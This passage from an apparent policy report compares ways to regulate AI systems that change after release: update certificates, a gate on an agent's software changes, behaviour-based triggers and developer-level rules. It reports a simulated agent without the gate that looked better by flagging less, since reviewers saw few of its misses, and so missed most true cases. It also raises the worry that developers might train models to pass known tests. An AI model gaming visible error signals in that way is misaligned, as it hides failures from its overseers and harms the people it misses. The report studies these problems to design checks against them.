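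Models that other people had fine-tuned and published behaved similarly. Ten of them answered 6–14% of the questions differently from their original models, but their overall accuracy differed by no more than 1.7 points. A version of Llama adapted to Russian gave different answers to 14.1% of the questions in English.

Anchoring penalises the new version during training if it departs from the old version's answers on a separate set of questions:

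total error = error on the new task + β × departure from the old answers.

The table uses β = 1. Raising β to 10 cut the leakage of the Qwen medical update to 1.4%. With a suitable β, all the medical and legal updates received certificates at the 5% limit, as did updates that taught the models a new rule for filing news stories. Certifying them took between 200 and 1,750 questions. The results held on questions that Usama and Qadir had set aside until the end. But anchored training improved Qwen's medical accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.2 points, compared with 2.8 for ordinary training.

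### What a certificate would mean for job applicants

The method should suit the CV-ranking tool fairly well, because inviting or rejecting someone is a definite decision. The vendor could declare that an update affects only warehouse jobs and then certify that it changed no more than 5% of decisions about applicants for other jobs.

But 5% of 10,000 applicants is 500 people, and they might all belong to the same group. In an extreme case that Usama and Qadir found, one anchored update leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about nine in ten answers in one category of questions. They recommend a separate certificate for each category that matters. A recruitment vendor would need certificates for at least women, older applicants and people with gaps in their employment.

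A certificate also doesn't show that the changes inside the declared area are improvements. And a developer could reduce leakage to zero by declaring that the update might affect everything. An overly broad conformity assessment has the same loophole, but here it would be easy to spot because each certificate should include the share of traffic the declaration covers.

Frequent updates are harder to deal with because the certified limits add up. After 20 updates at 5% each, the limits allow every answer to have changed. A product with a new version every five hours would reach that point in about four days. Actual drift can be much smaller. After four anchored updates in a row, 4.3% of Qwen's answers outside all the declared areas differed from the original model's, compared with 19.0% after four ordinary updates. The developer can avoid adding up the limits by comparing the latest version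 directly with the version originally assessed. This would also help make concrete CERRE's idea of periodically checking whether small updates have together become a substantial modification.

The method fails for open-ended chat. An unchanged model's responses vary so much between runs that no version could be certified, even at a 10% limit. Most attempts with Mistral also failed at the 5% limit. All the main tests used benchmark questions in one format, so it is unclear how well the certificates would work on live traffic.

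### Letting an agent change only its software

A lender could avoid some of these difficulties by freezing the model's weights and controlling every change to the software around it. Akhtyamov tested such a design on a simulated queue of compliance alerts. Each alert concerned a company owner whose name resembled one on an official list or in negative news coverage. The agent had to flag or clear the alert, based partly on how much of the company the person owned.

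Partway through each run, the regulator reinterprets the rule. It might raise the ownership threshold from 25% to 40%, stop counting some types of match, or require the agent to calculate ownership through a chain of companies. For example, somebody who owns 60% of a firm that owns 40% of the customer has an effective stake of 24%. After the reinterpretation, the old software flags too many people and has to adapt.

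The agent first tries small edits, such as a different threshold. If these keep failing, it tries replacing the whole check with another from a fixed library. Each proposed change has to pass a gate with two conditions:

- On past cases, it must significantly reduce the type of error that prompted it.
- It must not turn more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions into mistakes.

The software records the result in a tamper-evident log before the change takes effect.

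Akhtyamov compared ten arrangements, each over 90 runs. Five served mainly as reference points, including one with no adaptation and one in which an engineer installs the right fix after 2,000 cases. The other five had these results:

| Arrangement | Changes proposed | Admitted | Harmful changes admitted | Runs that ended with over 10% of true flags missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
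| Small edits only | 5,315 | 111 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacements only | 2,443 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate with outdated labels | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No gate | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 |

Without the gate, the agent adopted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. In the simulation, analysts review every alert the agent flags but only 5% of those it clears, so they see its false alarms but few of the cases it misses. The agent could therefore appear to improve by flagging less, and in one setting it ended up missing 80% of the people it should have flagged. Recruitment has the same imbalance, since employers meet the weak candidates a tool recommends but rarely the good ones it rejects.

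The gate blocked one change of this kind, an agent's proposal to ignore matches with official lists. The change would have removed 287 false alarms in the past cases and added only four, but it would also have made 12.9% of the previously correct decisions wrong.

When the new rule differed most from the old one, the gate also made the opposite mistake. It rejected exactly the right replacement 24 times, and the agent failed to recover in five of ten runs. Doubling the tolerance to 1% solved this without admitting any harmful changes. With labels based on the old rule, the gate rejected every change, because a correct repair looked like a mistake. People therefore have to write the new rule and relabel the past cases with it before the agent can adapt.

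### How far the simulation can be trusted

Akhtyamov acknowledges several limits of this evidence. The "agent" was a fixed rule with a 2% rate of random errors, proposals came from a random search, and the library always contained the right replacement. A check for harmful changes found none, but it was a weak test because its past cases came from the same stream as the gate's. The data had no protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, which is a serious omission for lending. The simulation shows that the gate can select sensible changes from a short list, but a language model writing its own instructions could propose changes that are much harder to test.

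The design still has a legal advantage, because a provider can list the permitted edits, the library and the conditions of the gate in its technical documentation. That would make the changes "pre-determined" in a much more literal sense than future weights can be.

The gate would be harder to apply to an agent's memory. If the recruitment agent's notes about managers are exempt, they can change its rankings unchecked. If every note must pass, the gate will probably reject nearly all of them, because a note about one manager would rarely produce a significant improvement across thousands of past cases.

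### Triggers based on behaviour

A law could require a review whenever a model's behaviour has changed enough, instead of listing types of change. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues developed this idea for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025). Under their framework, a regulator could measure the change in behaviour directly by testing both versions, or predict it from features of the modification, such as the method, data and compute.

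Direct measurement can compare the versions' overall abilities or their individual answers. Only comparing individual answers would reliably catch changes like those in the medical and legal updates, where average scores stayed stable.

Prediction takes less work than testing, but it needs evidence that the chosen feature tracks behaviour. Usama and Qadir's results suggest that compute often doesn't. When they fully fine-tuned Qwen on the same medical examples for the same number of passes, using essentially the same compute, leakage was 6.1% with a small step size and 12.7% with one ten times larger. A much better predictor was the shift in answer probabilities between the old and new versions on questions outside the declared area. Across 256 trained versions, its rank correlation with leakage was 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. But calculating it means running both versions on a set of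 questions, so it saves little work compared with testing them directly.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for how much change makes a model new. They consider that a legal and policy decision, and they don't think an altered model becomes a different one at any objective point. They also leave open how much of the software around the model the test should cover. If it covers none, the test excludes an agent's tools and memory.

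Another problem with triggers based on dangerous capabilities is that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Regulation is partly meant to help answer these questions, so it can't wait until they are answered. A model's measured capability also depends on the tools and computing power available during the test. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is easier to determine than the most the model could do.

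Compute has practical advantages over these proposals. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. The European Commission (2025) says that the collection containing the behavioural study informed its guidelines on general-purpose models, but the guidelines still use a third of the original training compute as their main indicator.

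Compute is only an indicator under those guidelines, so the Commission could combine the two approaches by adding a short set of before-and-after tests as a second indicator. A firm that fine-tunes a model for customer service could probably afford to run them, and the tests would be more likely than a compute threshold to catch a small but harmful fine-tune. Developers might train their models to pass known tests, so the Commission would have to keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly.

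### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, such as those whose annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a certain amount. This would avoid the question of when a model becomes a new one. The rules would cover a developer's activities as a whole, including its security and its use of AI inside the company. They compare this with the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly.

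One of their arguments against compute thresholds is that continuous learning makes training compute hard to define. If a model learns while people use it, a regulator has to decide whether the compute used to run it counts as training. If it all counts, popular models will cross the threshold however capable they are. If only some of it counts, the law needs a way to separate learning from ordinary use, and the two may not separate cleanly. A rule based on the developer's spending avoids this problem. With a threshold of $1 billion a year, a company that spends $2 billion has the same duties whether it releases one model or a new version every five hours.

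A developer-based rule could also cover changes that don't involve training. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a company's internal policies could require extra review when the company gives a model more time to reason, or when new software around the model gives it unexpected abilities. Such a policy might have applied to the changes in Claude Code's reasoning and instructions, but the review would still have needed a test that could find the fault.

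The proposal excludes most systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit it to frontier AI companies, perhaps five to ten in the United States, and say they are not considering how to regulate narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims. A small vendor's CV-ranking tool or a lender's credit-scoring system would need other rules.

Goemans and colleagues support regulating developers as one layer among several, but they list further weaknesses. Regulating developers doesn't work well for open-weight models, which anyone can modify after release. Licensing could protect established companies from competitors, and companies might treat the rules as a box-ticking exercise.

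The last concern has some basis in recent experience. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that three states now have laws on safety frameworks, but ARI says that no US law requires a developer's practices to be adequate for the risks. Regulating the developer therefore achieves little if the developer also decides what is safe enough.

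An industry body with legal powers might close the gaps. The US executive branch is considering such a body for AI, according to an article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Critics expect that the industry would control the body or that its rules would stifle development. The article argues that careful design of the body's governance and supervision can limit both dangers, which is plausible but untested for AI.

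### Which changes each proposal would catch

The table below assumes that firms follow each proposal. "Yes" means that the proposal would reveal the change or stop it from taking effect without a check.

Certificates could extend to an agent's memory and prompts if the provider compared saved states of the agent. Nannini and colleagues recommend keeping these saved states, but nobody has tested certificates this way.

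A changed environment is the hardest case to cover. When a new scam appears, a fraud detector still gives the same answers to the same inputs, so comparing versions of it won't reveal the problem. Someone has to test it on recent cases. Akhtyamov's agents recovered from a changed environment, but only after people had written down the new rule.

| Change after release | Clearer guidance | Update certificates | Gate on software changes | Behaviour trigger | Regulating the developer |
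|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights updated in use | Partly; someone must measure the effect | Partly; by comparing saved versions | Yes; forbids it | Yes, if tests are repeated | Large developers only |
| Retraining by the provider | Yes | Yes, for definite decisions | Yes; forbids it | Yes | Large developers only |
| Fine-tuning by a third party | Yes, in high-risk systems | Yes, for definite decisions | Only if the third party uses the gate | Yes | Rarely; most are too small |
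| Memory or retrieved documents | Partly | Untested | No | Only if it covers whole systems | Large developers only |
| New prompts, tools or software | Yes, in high-risk systems | Untested | Yes | Only if it covers whole systems | Large developers only |
| A changed environment | No | No | Partly; people must supply the new rule | Only with recent test cases | Only if monitoring is required |
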